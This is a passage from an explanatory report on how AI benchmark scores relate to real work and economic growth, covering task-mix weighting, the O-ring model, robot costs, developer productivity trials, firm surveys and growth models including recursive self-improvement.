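A category counts as covered once any task falls into it, so the figures overstate coverage. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up only 0.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark developers choose fields where tasks are easy to specify and answers are easy to check. The study's figures for single benchmarks can also be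 rough. For example, its finding that the Remote Labor Index covers 21.7% of domains is based on only nine of that benchmark's tasks.

Filling these gaps with tests like GDPval would be expensive. Wan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent more than $500,000 on GDPval's tasks, which cover 44 occupations, fewer than 5% of the total. Instead, they had language models write test questions for all 2,087 work activities and other models judge the answers. To check this method, they spent less than $1,000 building tests for 43 of GDPval's occupations. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's.

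A correlation of 0.67 means that one ranking accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other. That is good for such cheap tests, and in most comparisons they predicted GDPval at least as well as general capability benchmarks did. But a rank correlation doesn't measure whether a model is as good as a professional. GDPval also requires finished documents, while the cheap tests require single answers. Of the tests based on real conversations, 37 had a clear winner, and gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, won 35 of them, even though the field included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may be the best of the ten models at such questions, or the judge may favor its style.

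### A firm's own mix of tasks

Even a benchmark that covered every occupation would have to weight each kind of task, and no firm's mix of work would match those weights exactly. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economics working paper, models the effect of this mismatch. "Jagged" means that a system does well on some tasks and badly on others. In the model, losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks a firm does most are those the system handles worst.

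In its simplest form, the difference is

*D* − *B* = Σ (*w* − *b*) × *f*

*B* is the model's failure rate on the benchmark and *D* is its failure rate in the firm. For each kind of task, *b* is its share of the benchmark, *w* is its share of the firm's work and *f* is the model's failure rate on it. The sum runs over all kinds of tasks. The table gives an invented example with two models and two firms.

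| Kind of task | Model 1 fails | Model 2 fails | Share of benchmark | Share of work, tax office | Share of work, press office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 5% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Letters | 10% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Spreadsheets | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Searching old files | 60% | 30% | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Model 1 fails on 25% of the benchmark and Model 2 on 30%, so Model 1 ranks higher. Model 1 fails on only 12% of the work in the press office, but on 42.5% in the tax office. Model 2 fails on 30% of every type of task, so it would be the better choice for the tax office.

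A firm's mix of tasks also determines which improvements are worth paying for. Halving Model 1's failures at searching files would cut its failure rate by 7.5 points on the benchmark but by 18 points at the tax office. Gans concludes that developers should publish results by type of task, so that each firm can apply its own weights. A firm can also audit its task mix before it commits to a system.

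The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how common or how large such gaps are. Results from GDPx suggest that they can be large. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average of any model but scored zero in both law and finance, so a law firm could not have relied on its overall rank when choosing a model.

### Tasks that depend on each other

Even a correct weighting treats tasks as separate. Suppose a job has five linked tasks, and the client accepts the result only if all five are acceptable. GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks. If each of the five tasks also has a 74% chance of being acceptable, and failures are independent, then, as with the ten-step tax return, we multiply the probabilities, and the whole job has a 0.74⁵, or about 22%, chance of success.

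Failures in real work are often correlated. A model that misunderstands a client's business may get everything wrong for that client and nearly everything right for the next. Suppose 70% of clients are straightforward, with a 95% success rate on each task, and 30% are unusual, with a 25% success rate. The average per task is still 74%, but the model now completes the whole job for 54% of clients. More jobs also succeed if a person reviews each task before the next one starts and repairs the failures they catch.

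| Assumption | All five tasks acceptable |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no checking | 22% |
| Straightforward and unusual clients, no checking | 54% |
| Failures always occur together, no checking | 74% |
| Independent failures, a person catches and repairs half | 50% |
| Independent failures, a person catches and repairs 80% | 77% |

Checking every task requires five reviews per job, which may use up much of the time saved. The 74% may also be too low a starting point. Professionals considered many GDPval outputs good enough to use even when they preferred the human version, so a client with ordinary standards might accept more than 22% of the finished jobs.

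Wang and colleagues found that agents' success rates fell sharply as tasks involved more steps, even in software engineering, where agents have had the most practice. This fits the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how independent the failures were.

Economists have a model for work of this kind, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

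*Y* = *k* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

*Y* is the value of the output, *k* is its value when every task is done perfectly, and each *q* is the quality of one task, between 0 and 1. If any task has a quality of zero, the output is worthless.

In this model, automating most of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable. Suppose a person improves one of five tasks from 0.8 to 0.9. If the other four are at 0.5, this adds 0.6% of *k*. If AI has raised the other four to 0.9, the same improvement adds 6.6%, more than ten times as much. The remaining task is then a bottleneck task, one that other tasks depend on and that limits total output until someone automates it.

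Exposure scores add up a job's tasks. If AI can do 80% of them, a simple sum suggests that a firm needs a fifth of the staff. But under the O-ring model, the firm may need all its staff until AI can do the last task too. Anthropic cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb showing that, if jobs fit this model, employment effects might appear only once AI has reached every task to some degree. For simplicity, Anthropic's own analysis still ranks jobs by their average exposure.

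Most occupations probably fall between the two models. A wrong dose can undo everything else a hospital does for a patient, but a dull newsletter barely affects the value of an accountant's tax returns. O\*NET lists an occupation's tasks but not which of them have to succeed together, so we can't tell from exposure scores alone which model fits a given job.

### Able to do the work but too expensive

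Even when AI can do every task, firms will use it only if they are willing to pay for it. The clearest measurements are for robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, which make up 34% of all working hours, but that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Anthropic used Claude to help rate the tasks, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. The ratings run from E0, for tasks that robots can't do, to E3, for tasks they can do in open surroundings such as public streets. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that 49.8% of physical tasks are at E1, where a robot needs a setting built around it, such as an assembly line. Only about 24% are at E2 or E3. For many of the tasks that robots are rated as able to perform, a firm would therefore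 have to rebuild its premises first.

Hand packers are among the few workers whom robots can undercut. A robot costs $45,400 a year and a person $49,000, a saving of 7% that some firms may not consider worth the disruption. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, robots cost between 3.8 and nearly 6 times as much as people. Cleaning robots are often slower and do only part of the job, and welding robots need other equipment for the work around the weld. Robots are also most capable in low-paid jobs, which makes it harder for them to compete on cost. El Español puts average pay at $22.88 an hour in the jobs most exposed to robots and $52.97 in unexposed ones.

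Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. If the whole cost of a robot fell at that rate and wages stayed the same, a robot that now costs 3.8 times as much as a worker would take 44 years to cost the same.

Prices have recently fallen much faster than that. The average price of humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, or about 47% a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. At that rate, breaking even would take about two years. That estimate is too optimistic for most jobs, because installation, maintenance and supervision don't get cheaper as fast as the robots, and the average price also falls if a company starts selling simpler models. But the 40-year estimate depends so heavily on the price trend that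 it is more useful as a warning about today's costs than as a forecast.

Reliability also affects cost. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, caution that a system that seems to have solved a task in a demonstration may perform it unreliably in deployment. If a packing robot needs a technician for an hour a day, at $40 an hour and 250 days a year, that adds $10,000 a year and makes the robot more expensive than the human packer.

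Software that a firm has to adapt to its own work can fail the same test. Suppose a camera system that finds scratches on glass costs $60,000 a year to set up and run. A workshop has five employees who earn $50,000 each and spend a tenth of their time looking for scratches, so the system would replace $25,000 of work and lose money. In a factory with fifty such employees, it would replace $250,000 of work. Even if the factory's system cost twice as much, it would save $130,000 a year without using a more capable model.

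## Whether higher scores have shown up in real work

Exposure scores and cost comparisons predict what AI could change at work. By 2026, researchers could check these predictions against what people and firms had produced. The most detailed evidence comes from software development, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do.

### Timing developers with and without AI

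Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, which took two hours each on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

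Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so anyone who went by that score would also have expected AI to speed up the work.

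The developers averaged five years' experience on their projects, which were large and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not occur in other settings or with later models.

METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so both include zero.

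METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and nothing on the others. The true saving is 18%, but if she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than it measured. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers.

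Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial shows how wrong people's answers about AI's help can be. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much AI raised the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, she has worked ten times as fast, but the dashboard may add little to her project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

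The same problem affects estimates based on records of AI use. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on the true gain.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

One possible reason for the disappointing first trial is that code can pass a benchmark's tests even though a project's maintainers would reject it. METR (2026) checked this by having four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without telling them who had written the fixes.

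The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the results so that 68% counts as 100%. For example, a model whose fixes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower than on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed those tests.

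Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, while others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. SWE-bench's tests also have the opposite fault of rejecting valid fixes, but METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it checked. The models had just one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. But reading a score of 60% as 60% of problems solved would have been far too optimistic.

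### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program. Colleagues can review the change before they merge it into the main version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed one company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that ended with Claude Opus 4.6. Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

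That figure also reflects the effects of every other change at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By this more cautious estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain over the whole period at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

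The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total number tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
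| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence that quality held up. But that share wouldn't show problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain.

The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged everyone to experiment, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial used large, mature projects, so its result may be due as much to the kind of code as to the older AI models.

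### From code to software that people use

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

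| Measure | Compared with before | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times | Counts all code, however wordy |
| Commits | 2.8 times | Counts changes that a developer has bundled and saved |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Counts changes ready for others to review |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Shows whether the work extends to more projects |
| Releases | 1.3 times | Counts versions packaged for users |

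The often quoted 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits, and the 30% rise to releases. The release figure includes no effect from agents that work on their own, because they can't publish a release themselves. It also depends heavily on Claude Code. Developers who adopted that tool published 29% more releases, while those who adopted GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex to work alongside them published hardly any more. The tool may not explain this difference, because people who chose Claude Code may have differed from the others.

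Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fit the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. With the best-fitting values, and with human effort unchanged, the formula is

*y* = (0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the growth factor at one stage and *y* is the growth factor at the next. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula then predicts 1.55 times as many changed files, compared with a measured 1.51. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, so in this model they must also help at later stages.

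A release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps for Android phones and the Chrome browser also increased. But in all three stores, the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months, which they measured by ratings for Apple and downloads for the other two, stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

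The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time for more apps, however good they are. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have been more valuable.

### What firms report

Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from surveys, and their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and since then about use "in any business function". With the new wording, the share of businesses reporting AI use was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

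A chart that joins answers to the old and new survey questions shows a jump in adoption that comes partly from the change of question. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the old question and estimated in November 2025 that AI use had fallen to 11%, weighting firms by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, used the new question and found 32% with similar weighting between November 2025 and January 2026. AI use can't have tripled in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from how the researchers asked and counted.

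Many firms and workers have adopted AI only to a limited extent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The share of workers using generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). But daily use at work barely changed, rising from 12.1% of working-age adults in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later, according to figures from the same survey cited by Mint.

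Firms report even smaller effects. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes the survey that Nick Bloom cited, which covered nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% expected no effect.

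In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. The 37% is hard to compare with the executives' answers, because profit can rise without any change in productivity. But both surveys suggest that firms adopt AI well before they notice a benefit.

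Results are similar among small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 former participants in a Goldman Sachs training programme. Only 18% of the AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations. While 93% of users reported a positive impact, 84% said AI had not changed their staff numbers. People who joined a business training programme may be unusually ready to try new tools.

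### Young workers

Some of the clearest evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from workers at the start of their careers. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The economists found no widespread job losses.

Remote work could also explain why young people have lost ground in the jobs most exposed to AI. Many of these jobs can be done from home, and firms with remote staff may prefer experienced applicants because beginners are harder to train remotely. Researchers could test this by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in their exposure to AI. If AI is responsible, young people should have lost more ground in the more exposed jobs.

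Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap wouldn't show that firms produce more. A firm can stop hiring juniors because AI already does their work or because it expects AI to do it soon.

### What the laboratories earn

The best evidence that AI is already useful at work is how much customers pay for it. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Reuters cited one source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. None of these figures is audited, and the two from 2026 don't come from official company statements.

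If the sales figures are roughly right, sales have grown very fast, which is hard to explain if the tools are useless. But revenue measures what customers are willing to pay, and some pay before they know what they will gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Some of this spending replaced spending on Cursor, but Anthropic's sales to the company clearly grew much faster than the company's output.

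Even a small gain can also be worth paying for. At $856 a month, the tool costs about $10,300 a year. If a developer costs the firm $200,000 a year, the tool pays for itself when it makes the developer about 5% more productive. High revenue is therefore compatible with either a large or a modest effect on output.

### Why work has changed less than scores

This gap could exist because tests overstate what AI can do, firms are slow to adopt it, or statistics take time to show the effect.

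The best way to test the first explanation is to measure what heavy AI users produce, because slow adoption and late statistics matter much less for them. The results in software support it, since maintainers reject half of the code that passes the tests, and releases rise far less than commits. But commits nearly tripled, so AI has greatly increased the kind of activity that coding benchmarks try to measure. Part of the mistake is reading a coding score as a prediction about finished software.

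Slow adoption probably matters more in the rest of the economy. If the firms using AI employ 32% of workers and AI makes those workers 3% more productive, output per worker rises by only about 1% nationally. The 3% figure is consistent with a study reported in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?* (Fisher, 2025), in which AI saved workers 2.8% of their time, or about 13 minutes a day, with no change yet in their earnings or hours.

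If adoption is the main obstacle, firms should get more out of the same model as they learn to use it and reorganise, whereas if ability is the main obstacle, they should gain mainly when a better model arrives. The two large software studies disagree about which it is. He and colleagues found that a developer's gain grew with accumulated use, but they couldn't separate this from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit the models, because the gains of early Claude Code users fell and then levelled off with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before rising sharply with Opus 4.5. A company could settle the question for its own staff by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams while the others keep the old one for a year.

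The third explanation has some support in the national figures. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first saw no effect of AI in these figures, but in March 2026, after a large upward revision, he concluded that they were showing signs of productivity gains. But late statistics can't explain why 89% of executives saw no effect in their own firms. If official figures have missed real gains, firms' own records of orders filled or cases closed per employee should already show them, and later revisions should raise the official figures most in the industries that use AI most.

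## From automated tasks to economic growth

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth vary widely. One well-known estimate is that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, while in some growth models the economy can double every few years. Much of the difference comes from how forecasters convert automated tasks into output.

### What "transformative" means

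Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition gives no numerical threshold, so researchers who want one often use a growth rate. They call growth "explosive" if world output rises by 30% a year, about ten times its recent pace. Output would then double every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3% growth.

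Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy uses shares of work instead. He weights the cognitive tasks that people did in 2020 by their economic value, and asks when AI could readily perform 20% of them and when it could perform 100%. He measures the speed of the transition by the time between those two points. Keeping the list of tasks fixed at 2020 avoids one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to AGI definitions, that people move on to other work once a machine takes over a task.

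AI could pass Davidson's second threshold without passing the growth threshold. It might do all the cognitive work that people did in 2020 while output grows by only a few per cent a year, either because firms adopt it slowly or because physical work limits production. Economists need a model of the economy to estimate a growth rate from the share of tasks AI can do.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's 0.7%

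The simplest conversion uses Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, is roughly

TFP gain = cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

If writing letters accounts for 5% of all costs in an economy and AI makes writing them 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 1% more with the same resources.

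*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies this to the whole US economy over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) breaks Acemoglu's calculation into four factors and repeats it with its own figures.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
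| Labour's share of the costs | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's result is the product 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.70%. He estimated 0.71% in his April 2024 draft and no more than 0.66% in a later version. He thinks even this may be too high, because the available studies cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. Accounting for these harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to below 0.55%.

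The economics blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) points out that 0.71% is the gain over the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The blogger would have found 0.71 points a year plausible, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is almost ten times Acemoglu's, although no single factor differs by much more than threefold. Using only their exposed share raises his result from 0.7% to 2.1%. Using only their profitable share raises it to 1.5%, and using only their saving raises it to 1.0%. Taking the lowest and highest values they found for each factor gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

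The case for the higher exposure figure, 60%, is fairly weak. It comes from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, while Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The 60% is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to a share of GDP.

Their argument about the profitable share is better. The 23% comes from a computer vision study, which found that at current costs AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Using that figure for a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, in line with one estimate for computing, the share rises to about 50% within ten years, and if they fall by 50% a year, to about 80%. Total costs may fall more slowly, as with robots, but they are unlikely to stay at their 2024 level.

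The 40% saving is the average result of three early studies, including one in which programmers were 55.8% more productive on a narrowly defined task. Both calculations treat a rise in output per worker as an equal fall in cost, which slightly overstates the saving. For example, if a worker produces 25% more per hour, each unit costs 20% less.

Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got results between these two. *Miracle or Myth?* models how gains in one industry affect the others and estimates that AI will raise annual TFP growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points. A follow-up by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, depending on how fast firms adopt it.

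Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect on growth by comparing it with earlier technologies instead of counting tasks. When European factories electrified, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932. The spread of computers and the internet raised it in the US from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007. In both cases, growth later fell below its original rate. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. Aghion and Bunel expect the gain from using AI to produce goods and services to be temporary too, because it ends once everyone has adopted the technology.

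This kind of estimate cannot give explosive growth, however well AI does on tests. Even if AI could profitably help with every task in the economy and save 40% of the labour cost of each, the formula would give a gain of 23% over ten years, or about 2 points a year. The formula adds up one-off savings on existing work and holds cost shares at their starting values. That is reasonable for small changes but not for very large ones.

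### When tasks are complements

The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) points out that a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to meet clients, have the work reviewed and wait for court dates. These tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. A bottleneck task, as in the O-ring model, can therefore limit an entire economy as well as a single job.

Economists often describe this with a production function that has two groups of tasks:

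*Y* = (*a* × *x*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *z*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

*Y* is output, *x* is the amount of work done in the tasks that AI can automate, and *z* is the amount done in the rest. All three start at 1. The automated tasks make up a share *a* of costs at the start. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one group can replace the other. At 0 they are useless without each other, and at 1 or above, enough of one can make up for almost any shortage of the other. With *σ* at 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes

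*Y* = 1 / (*a* / *x* + (1 − *a*) / *z*)

If AI makes half of the tasks ten times as productive and nothing else changes, output is 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times its starting level. With unlimited productivity in those tasks, the 0.05 falls to zero and output doubles. If the automated share is 90%, output can rise at most tenfold.

The gains shrink because the automated work becomes a small share of costs. The first doubling of productivity in half of the tasks raises output by 33%. Once productivity in those tasks has risen tenfold, they account for only 9% of costs, and another doubling raises output by less than 5%.

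The calculation so far assumes that nobody changes jobs. If workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, *z* rises too. The last column of the table assumes that labour is the only input, that workers move to wherever they add the most, and that they are as productive in their new tasks as the people already doing them.

| Share of tasks automated | Productivity in those tasks | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move |
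|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 50% | Unlimited | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 6.8 times |
| 90% | Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

If half the tasks are automated and productivity on them is unlimited, twice as many people work on the other half, so those tasks produce twice as much and the limit on output doubles again. With 90% automated, ten times as many people work on the rest. In a real economy, few accountants could retrain as surgeons, and those who did would need operating theatres, so the result would fall somewhere between the two columns.

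Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output almost 14 times. In this model, that requires unlimited productivity in 93% of tasks if workers stay in those tasks, but only 73% if they can all move to the others. After that, growth stops until AI automates more tasks. A tenfold rise in output is 26% growth a year over ten years, or 12% a year over twenty.

The results also depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy with very capable AI. If half the tasks are automated and workers stay in their current tasks, unlimited productivity in the automated tasks raises output by 19% with an elasticity of 0.2, but 16-fold with an elasticity of 0.8. That difference is much larger than the one between Acemoglu's figure for the labour saving and Aghion and Bunel's.

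### The case for explosive growth

Supporters of the explosive view reply that the calculation keeps the number of workers fixed and leaves out the possibility that AI could produce new ideas.

In standard growth models, firms can build more machines but not more workers, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If AI systems can do nearly everything workers do, firms can add labour by buying chips, and returns no longer diminish. For example, if a dollar of AI equipment produces a dollar of output a year, owners reinvest 40% of that output, and 10% of the equipment wears out each year, both equipment and output grow by 30% a year. If a dollar of capital instead produces 33 cents of output a year, owners reinvest 25% of that output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year, growth is about 3% a year.

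The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. No human workforce has ever grown that fast. However, companies achieved this growth by spending a rising share of their money on chips, and they can't keep raising that share indefinitely unless AI makes the rest of the economy grow faster.

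The second mechanism is research. New ideas raise the productivity of everything else, but they get harder to find, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. If AI does the research, higher output pays for more AI systems, which find more ideas and raise output again. According to World Commerce Review, the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outpaces diminishing returns.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) discuss the possibility of such a "singularity" and why it might not happen. They conclude that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve. This also applies to research. Aghion and Bunel note that AI can suggest millions of possible new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

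Epoch AI's GATE model combines the two mechanisms in a feedback loop. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, part of which is reinvested. The model also has bottlenecks, but they matter less as AI automates the tasks that cause them.

Even supporters of this view are uncertain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They list regulation, physical limits and problems with controlling AI as reasons it might not happen. In another model the paper cites, growth exceeds 18% a year after AGI, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

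### Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

AI would probably automate the search for new ideas first in AI research itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They stress that automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee it, because even a fully automated laboratory will slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

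Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

Algorithmic progress here means reaching the same capability with less computing power. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and if it is below 1, the effect dies out.

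Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when computing power or efficiency increases 2.7-fold. The second factor must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

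They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 per point. The full product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, well below 1. Reaching 1 would have required a nearly twelvefold productivity gain.

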